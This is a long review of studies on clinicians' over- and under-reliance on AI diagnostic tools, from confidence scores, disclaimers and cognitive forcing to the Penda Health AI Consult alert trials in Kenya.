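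Pathologists still missed a cancer 35 times while using the AI, and in 19 of those readings the AI had missed it too. All 19 involved the same six slides, each of which had a low confidence score. Without AI, pathologists sometimes diagnosed four of the six correctly. Specialists made milder mistakes on these slides, while less experienced pathologists followed the AI even when it predicted normal tissue. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced readers did not take the score into account, although everyone had received a written guide and a video tutorial. They suggest a pop-up for low-confidence outputs.

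Pathologists sometimes overruled the AI even when its confidence was high. In 15 other readings that missed a cancer, the AI had correctly identified it, usually with high confidence, but the pathologists downgraded it to a precancerous change. They also corrected all three cases in which the AI mistook a precancerous change for cancer, including two marked high confidence.

The meaning of the percentage may have caused part of the difficulty. The score was the difference between the model's two highest diagnosis probabilities. If those were 55% and 40%, the score would be 15%, even though the model gave its top diagnosis a 55% chance of being right. A pathologist who read "15%" as that chance would be badly misled. Every AI-assisted reading included the score, so the study can't show whether the pathologists would have done better or worse without it.

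Smaller and less direct studies support the same conclusion. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an uncertainty score with each classification of a blood cell, but agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the researchers added an explanation of what made the model uncertain, the experts became more confident in right predictions with low uncertainty and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. In both cases, the score was already a good guide to whether the prediction was right.

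*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) examined ways to present uncertainty in skin-cancer predictions. Participants were right in 53% of cases on their own and in 67% with help from an AI that was right in 80%. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong.

A tool's score may also stop being accurate when the tool moves to a new hospital. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 student and qualified radiographers a heat map and then a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had performed well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. Its feedback did not help when the AI was wrong, or help students when the image showed disease, but it helped otherwise. Developers who calibrated a score on the test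 images would have had no reason to expect so many errors, so they would need to check the score again on images from the hospital.

An uncertainty display can also raise clinicians' trust and speed, but these gains don't show whether clinicians catch more errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of spinal tuberculosis on MRI scans. Showing them where the AI was uncertain raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have checked efficiently by going straight to the uncertain areas, but they may also have looked less carefully at the other areas, where any confident mistakes would be.

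### When clinicians feel sure and the tool is wrong

Clinicians may need to see a tool's accuracy figure because, as an autism study suggests, they do not reliably become less sure of themselves when a tool misleads them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without.

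Clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 67% when it was wrong. The published percentages imply that only about 10 of the 42 assisted decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the trainees' 0% is based on only a few answers. Confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

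The software calculated a probability for each behaviour it labelled but did not display these probabilities. Users could move a slider that made the labelling stricter or more lenient and updated the suggested diagnosis as it moved. A clinician who saw the suggestion change after a small movement would have learned that the case was borderline. The slider was therefore a form of uncertainty display, but it took effort to use and could not reveal a mistake that stayed the same at every setting.

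In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dentists looking for early tooth decay without AI were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. AI raised their confidence in both cases. The gap narrowed among students and general dentists but remained clearer among dental radiologists. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reading mammograms changed their confidence after seeing AI output in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. Some of that change may have come from reading the same images twice.

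Displaying uncertainty can lower users' confidence without making it more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users felt less sure of their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their task performance, so lower confidence alone does not indicate better judgement.

### A vehicle-control task in which reasons helped and scores did not

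The best test of why a confidence score might fail comes from outside medicine. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. In half the missions, every student saw how the adviser had made its calculation, including which conditions it had taken into account and how they would affect each vehicle.

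Seeing the calculation made students' decisions faster and more accurate, and they found the work easier. Confidence information made no overall difference, although the students did use it. When the adviser was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of its recommendations, both wrong and right, and took longer to decide.

When there are only two options, rejecting a recommendation just because its confidence score is low makes sense only if such recommendations are wrong more than half the time. If "somewhat confident" advice is right in 65 of 100 missions, a student who always rejects it gets 35 right instead of 65. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots had to decide how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the automation's confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, even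 though it was sometimes right.

The calculation probably helped because students could check it against the facts on the screen, as the cost-benefit account predicts. The results are mixed even for vehicle control. In two earlier experiments by the same group, showing more of the reasoning made people more willing to agree with the adviser, and a third study found that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

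### Who benefits, and what they give up

Figures that vary from case to case have improved decisions more than an overall accuracy figure, but the direct comparison comes from lay people guessing incomes. None of the clinician experiments above compared the same advice with and without a confidence score and counted both kinds of error. Designers also cannot assume that clinicians will react as lay people do, since the two groups responded very differently to wrong advice in the skin-diagnosis experiments.

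Confidence scores cause under-reliance mainly on outputs that are right but carry a low score. This was a small problem in the income-guessing experiment, where participants followed right advice more often overall when they could see a score. In the puzzle experiment, participants mostly failed to use right answers labelled "low", and in the vehicle task the losses cancelled out the gains. Developers can estimate this under-reliance before release by counting how many right outputs would fall below the threshold for "low confidence", which for tool A in the example would be 260 of 800.

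The right level for that threshold depends on the user, because a trainee may do best to follow a tool that a specialist should ignore. A confident mistake is also most likely to mislead a trainee. If the screen shows only "low confidence", trainees must choose between their own judgement and the tool's, both of which are poor options. Telling them to ask a senior colleague would give them a better option, and would waste fewer of the tool's correct answers than telling them to ignore the tool.

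## Experiments on disclaimers, warnings and enforced checks

Users can ignore a confidence score, as some pathologists apparently did with the low-scoring larynx slides, so some designs require more of them. Users need only glance at a standing disclaimer. A warning tied to the case is meant to make them treat one patient's result differently, and some warnings also require a click to acknowledge. The most demanding designs withhold the advice until users have given their own answer, or at least had time to form one. Each step should make users less likely to follow bad advice, but it may also make them less likely to follow good advice.

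### How often chatbots still show disclaimers

Medical answers from chatbots now rarely include a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave a series of models 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, and excluded advice to see a doctor. The share of text answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

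Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses to medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26.9% of responses to mammograms, 68.8% to chest X-rays and 26.0% to skin images. The other three models from 2025 almost never included them, so the average across the four is about 10%.

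The disclaimers didn't always appear where they were most needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Image models added them more often to high-risk images. For example, GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of the most suspicious ones. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to how serious a case is, but a serious finding isn't necessarily uncertain. A disclaimer on a serious finding might lead a woman to delay a biopsy she needs, while another woman might be wrongly told that her mammogram is normal, without any disclaimer.

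Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. A language model did the counting, and people who also checked a sample found that 74% of those answers recommended seeing a professional. Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

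Disclaimers also appeared more often when the question seemed to come from a patient or relative (14% of answers) than from a clinician (6%). Both research teams sent their questions through the developers' programming interfaces, so their counts exclude any notice shown beneath the text box on a chatbot's website.

### General warnings, from one line to a 20-hour course

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer and two other designs with 400 people online. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. A control group saw plain advice. The other groups saw the advice with a standing note to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

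The three designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. That may be because people can check a logical argument by rereading it but can't count the hidden beans in a photograph. If so, a reminder to check is more useful for a drug dose that a clinician can look up than for a faint shadow on an X-ray.

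The experiment may also make disclaimers look more effective than they are. Participants answered only four questions, too few to grow used to the note, and even the control group had to commit to an answer first. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the results as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But participants did change their behaviour. They relied on the advice less, though they mostly didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

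Studies of how medical disclaimers affect the public are weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever, seven of them with disclaimers. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate. The study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect because their wording varied, everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently.

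*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, in bold and in a banner at the top. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so more credible. Disclaimers could plausibly backfire this way, but the survey is poor evidence of how often they do. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question evidently didn't measure what it was meant to.

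Stronger wording may not help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, while others received only information. The instruction seemed to improve performance in one experiment, but had no effect or a slightly negative one in the other three.

None of these studies tested disclaimers on clinicians, but a 2025 trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had received much more preparation than a disclaimer provides. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.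 For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group given the flawed set scored about 28 percentage points lower on the other three.

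Training alone was therefore not enough to protect these physicians. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that training was useless. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial did not measure how often physicians rejected sound recommendations, so it provides no evidence about under-reliance.

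### Warnings tied to the case

The closest test of a warning that appears only on doubtful cases comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment mainly about cognitive forcing. In it, 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals, suggested replacements and listed the carbohydrate savings and flavour match for each.

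In one version, a line stating the AI's confidence appeared only when the AI was uncertain. People who saw this version did not do significantly better than those who saw the same suggestions without the line. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The line also showed only a percentage, with no instruction and no mention of the consequences of an error.

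Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words, which narrows the warning to part of an answer. This changed reliance less than the other two designs and gave people a worse opinion of the system. The highlighting shows uncertainty about the next word, not about the facts. A model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" but a high probability to a wrong dose.

Chatbot answers often contain another kind of specific caution. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 541 answers about generalized anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against using it as the first treatment. These cautions are about the drug, so they can protect a patient who takes it but don't help anyone judge whether the rest of the answer is right.

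None of these experiments tested a tooltip on its own, although tooltips are central to the CardioAI proposal. A tooltip may suit a definition that users look up when needed. It is riskier for a limitation, because users can see the advice without opening the tooltip that contains the caution. A direct test would show one group of clinicians a limitation in a tooltip, a second group the same limitation in visible text, and a third group no limitation, and would record who opened the tooltip.

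### Mandatory clicks and the records they leave

A pop-up that users have to close interrupts them, but closing it doesn't prove that they read the warning. In the earlier four-stage example, if the pop-up made every clinician notice the warning, the share who change their behaviour would rise from 41% to 51%. That gain could fade if users learned to click without reading, as some of the clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands feared.

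None of these experiments isolated the effect of a mandatory click either. The mandatory red alerts in Kenyan clinics are a similar real-world case, but they are output alerts.

A click can also leave a record that the user saw a warning and went ahead. Radiologists seem to respond to what is on record, though not always in a way that helps the patient. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw "normal" or "abnormal" results that they believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong.

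In one session, radiologists were told that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that the results would be kept. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the AI's result was "abnormal". The table covers only the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed (AI said "normal", 4 X-rays) | Unneeded scans (AI said "abnormal", 8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
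| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, region boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led radiologists to miss more cancers and recommend more unneeded scans in every session with AI, although the increase in unneeded scans with boxes narrowly missed statistical significance. Radiologists recommended more unneeded scans when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels safer legally. A log meant to make clinicians careful could therefore make them more likely to agree with the tool. But if the results were deleted, the hospital could no longer check how often they had misled its doctors.

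Among cancers on X-rays the AI had called normal, the share radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, even though none of these X-rays had a box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved effort on other images, leaving radiologists more attention for these. Practice could also explain the drop, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. They also found more cancers with boxes when the AI was right, so there was no sign that the boxes reduced over-reliance by making them reject good advice.

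The comparison included five radiologists, after the team excluded a sixth who had doubted the cover story. They each read four X-rays per session, for a total of 20 readings, so the apparent benefit of the boxes was a difference of two or three readings. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient or lawyer would see their decisions.

### Making users think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of cognitive forcing with the meal photographs. In the first, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the second, they gave their own answer and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. The table gives the results for identifying the high-carbohydrate ingredient with these three designs and with the two that showed the suggestion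 immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse than those without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. It also didn't significantly improve results across all meals. The published averages imply that, on the meals the AI got right, people were correct about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss offset most of the gain on the meals it got wrong.

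Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex on average (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but both differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

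Forcing may also help some users more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of picking out the ingredient.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although the experiment was too small to rank them. If they do work equally well, the choice could depend on how much time each adds. A 30-second wait on each of 50 mammograms would add 25 minutes to a radiologist's day. A button that reveals the advice would add almost no time, but a hurried radiologist might press it every time before looking at the image.

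### Advice before or after the clinician's own reading

Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But clinicians can also anchor on their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment with veterinary radiologists. Those who saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray agreed with the AI more than those who first recorded a provisional reading, including when the AI was wrong. The second group rarely changed their reading when the AI disagreed.

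The AI was more accurate than the participants, so the second group rejected corrections it needed. The first group gained little either, because it also followed the AI's mistakes. Participants who saw the AI's findings from the start rated them more useful and felt that the AI improved their speed and confidence more. Clinicians may therefore resist seeing the findings later, even though that order protects them better from bad advice.

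Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin-diagnosis experiments, both physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI when its answer came first. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the answer came with reasons written by a language model. A fluent argument may be harder to set aside than a diagnosis alone once it has shaped how the physician looks at the image.

Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the doctor may matter less when both orders improve on working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with the AI, in either order, than with conventional resources alone. Neither order clearly outperformed the AI working alone. These averages don't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

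A framework described in UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* suggests that delaying AI advice may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills over the long term, because they still have to work through the case first. The framework leaves open whether advice should appear immediately, after an initial review or at the press of a button. An experiment lasting a few hours can't measure loss of skill, so its results could favour immediate advice even if that leaves doctors less able to catch mistakes years later.

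### Alternatives to the chat window

Clinicians can already think before they ask a chatbot, but many don't. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched seven clinicians use language models freely on complex written cases. They mostly typed simple questions to look something up or confirm what they already thought. They often scanned the answer for one supporting detail and moved on.

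The researchers then asked five other clinicians to write a note to a specialist, as they would for a referral, and use it as the prompt. This made the clinicians engage more deeply with the answers. Screens that laid out the AI's reasoning visually also made it easier for them to compare and criticise options. The clinicians disliked probabilities and nested menus, which is a problem for designers who plan to show confidence as a probability or list limitations in a nested menu. Rahdari and colleagues did not count how many errors the clinicians caught, so it is unclear whether the deeper engagement would have protected them from wrong advice.

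Another option is to keep the chat but withhold the conclusion. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, advice that only implied the answer helped people stick with their own judgement when they should, in both the logic and the estimation tasks. But the advice also took significantly longer to work through, and a busy clinician might just ask the chatbot for the answer.

Asking for the clinician's opinion first carries an extra risk with a chatbot, because the model may see that opinion too. The chatbot in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) had instructions to pause after receiving the case and ask whether the clinician wanted to paste in their own assessment. As the title indicates, what clinicians wrote could steer the model in either direction. If a clinician has missed a heart attack and the model agrees with them, the agreement looks like an independent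 second opinion, but the model may only be repeating the clinician's. Software could avoid this by withholding the clinician's assessment from the model until it has produced its own.

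## Field studies of colour-coded alerts in Kenyan clinics

A network of Kenyan clinics built AI Consult into its patient records. The tool comments on what the clinician has already written, so the clinician makes the first judgement, as in some cognitive forcing designs. Two large studies examined its use in ordinary consultations, while other patients waited.

The network, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years before a supervised internship and treat people of all ages, often with no senior colleague to ask.

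### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool sends the patient's record so far to GPT-4o, a language model, when a clinician finishes a field such as the notes or the diagnosis. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's setting and sample responses for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

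| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but may open it |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it, then change the record or carry on |

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea, although the stool test had found no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert appeared with the explanation that it was not indicated.

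The colours are output alerts, so none of them means that the model is unsure, that the notes contain too little information to judge or that the tool does badly on this kind of patient. The scale also combines the probability and severity of harm, which a clinician might want to know separately. Red is for problems where either is high, and yellow covers what Korom and colleagues call an ambiguous middle region. A yellow bell could mark a small problem that is almost certainly real or a serious one that is doubtful, and the clinician has to open it to find out which.

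### When to interrupt

The first version of Penda's tool, introduced in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 47% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Penda wanted to check every visit, so it made the second version run in the background.

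The team first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and found it awkward to take back. Running the check whenever the clinician left a field avoided this. But acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so the software checked the half-written notes in the next field and produced another pop-up. The team found this in testing and changed the rule.

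The team set the alert thresholds by describing to the model which gaps deserved a red alert and giving examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because they are important for choosing tests and making a diagnosis. Missing details of the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. The team thought these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how clinicians wrote their notes, so the team made the threshold more lenient. The threshold therefore reflects how much change clinicians could take on as well as how much an omission matters. A clinician who doesn't know this may assume that a history is complete if there is no red alert.

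Even with these adjustments, at least one category started red in about 45% of visits in the first weeks. A clinician with 20 patients would have seen pop-ups in about nine visits, and some clinicians complained of alert fatigue.

Originally, nothing appeared when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way. The green tick, added later, showed them that the check was over, but clinicians may also read a tick as approval of what they wrote.

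### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians in this group saw the colours, while for the other 49 the software ran in the background and logged the colours they would have seen. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 records.

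The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no alerts | Visits with an error, alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

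The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where the rating depends heavily on what the clinician wrote down. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked the same questions as before but recorded more of the answers would have appeared to make fewer errors.

Longer notes probably don't explain the whole improvement. The share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59.4% to 52.3%, and the share with a main diagnosis that was probably wrong fell from 26.5% to 23.2%. The reduction in diagnostic errors was about twice as large (31.5%) in visits where the model had returned red for the diagnosis, as one would expect if the alerts caused it.

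Physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement more likely hid part of a real difference than created a false one.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much its involvement could have affected the results, but an independent test is still needed.

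The benefit to patients was unclear. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the alerts and 13.0 without, a difference that would add more than an hour over 20 patients.

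### "Left in red" and the effect of coaching

Penda used the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red, to track whether clinicians acted on red alerts. If a clinician corrects the problem, the software checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. Because the software also ran silently for clinicians without the alerts, Penda could calculate the same rate for them.

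At the start, the rate of uncorrected problems was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians who had to acknowledge red pop-ups left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who saw no alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring sound advice.

Some alerts may not have reached clinicians in time. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and early on the red alerts did not appear reliably. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had left to collect medicine. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the model had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The investigators could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

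In March, Penda began to coach clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained what the tool did well and badly, and clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Each clinician also received their left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many of them. The AI group's rate then fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

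The reduction in diagnostic errors also grew, from 6.4% in the first month to 16.0% afterwards, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% to 12.7%. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching with much of this improvement, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in investigation errors became slightly smaller. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and clinicians had had more practice. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who used the improved software.

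Still, the early weeks offer little support for the idea that a good interface can replace training. Even a pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge changed little at first, and they learned about the tool's limitations from their colleagues rather than from the screen.

The left-in-red rate is a flawed target because it counts red alerts against clinicians even when the alerts are wrong. One clinician complained that the tool kept returning red for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. That clinician could have improved their ranking by prescribing tablets the patient would not keep down. Ranking clinicians by this measure encourages them to follow wrong alerts as well as right ones, so it may reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

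The share of visits that started red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Some may only have learned what the software checked for in the notes, but the share also fell when only treatment alerts were counted, which is harder to explain that way.

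The tenth of clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates cut them from 20% or less to zero, but not everyone improved. Among those with the highest rates, the figure began to rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They added no incentives to use the tool.

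The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could be due to chance.

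The raw figures favour one group and the adjusted figure favours the other, which can happen when the groups are distributed differently across clinics, as they were here. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. In a hypothetical example, treatment fails in 3% of patients at a difficult clinic and 1% at an easy one, and AI lowers these rates to 2.5% and 0.8%. If 80% of AI patients and 50% of control patients attend the difficult clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, although AI lowered the rate at both clinics.

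The trial provides stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Some control clinicians may already have used AI Consult, because the trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

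An expert panel rated 2,000 of the records. Those written with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating the model's text.

Measures that depended less on wording showed no clear benefit. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% in the control group, and both groups made new diagnoses of high blood pressure about as often. Few patients had a fever (145 and 170), so the trial could have missed a modest change. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore somewhat overstates the evidence, which is stronger for what clinicians wrote than for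 what they did.

### How clinicians responded to good and bad advice

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the advice was good, which the left-in-red rate doesn't measure. The panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and neutral in 40. In the other 42 cases (4.2%), it judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of all the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all.

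A flow diagram in the trial report shows how these responses varied with the quality of the advice. The last row of the table comes from the safety review of the earlier, button-operated version.

| Advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: safe (918 alerts) | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Trial: unsafe to some degree (42 alerts) | 21% | 38% | 40% |
| Earlier version: harmful (115 responses) | 22% | 37% | 42% |

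Clinicians rejected unsafe advice about twice as often as safe advice, so they were exercising some judgement. But they fully followed unsafe advice just as often as safe advice. Over-reliance on red alerts was between 21%, counting only the nine alerts that clinicians followed fully, and 60%, adding the 16 they followed in part. The range is wide because clinicians who partly followed unsafe advice may have left out the dangerous part. Both figures are also imprecise because there were only 42 alerts.

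Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, because far more of the advice was good. Clinicians completely ignored 206 safe alerts, about 23 for every unsafe one they followed fully. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and in 701 of these the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. The panel may have been too harsh, because it worked from records, which may not show that a patient could not pay for a test or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug.

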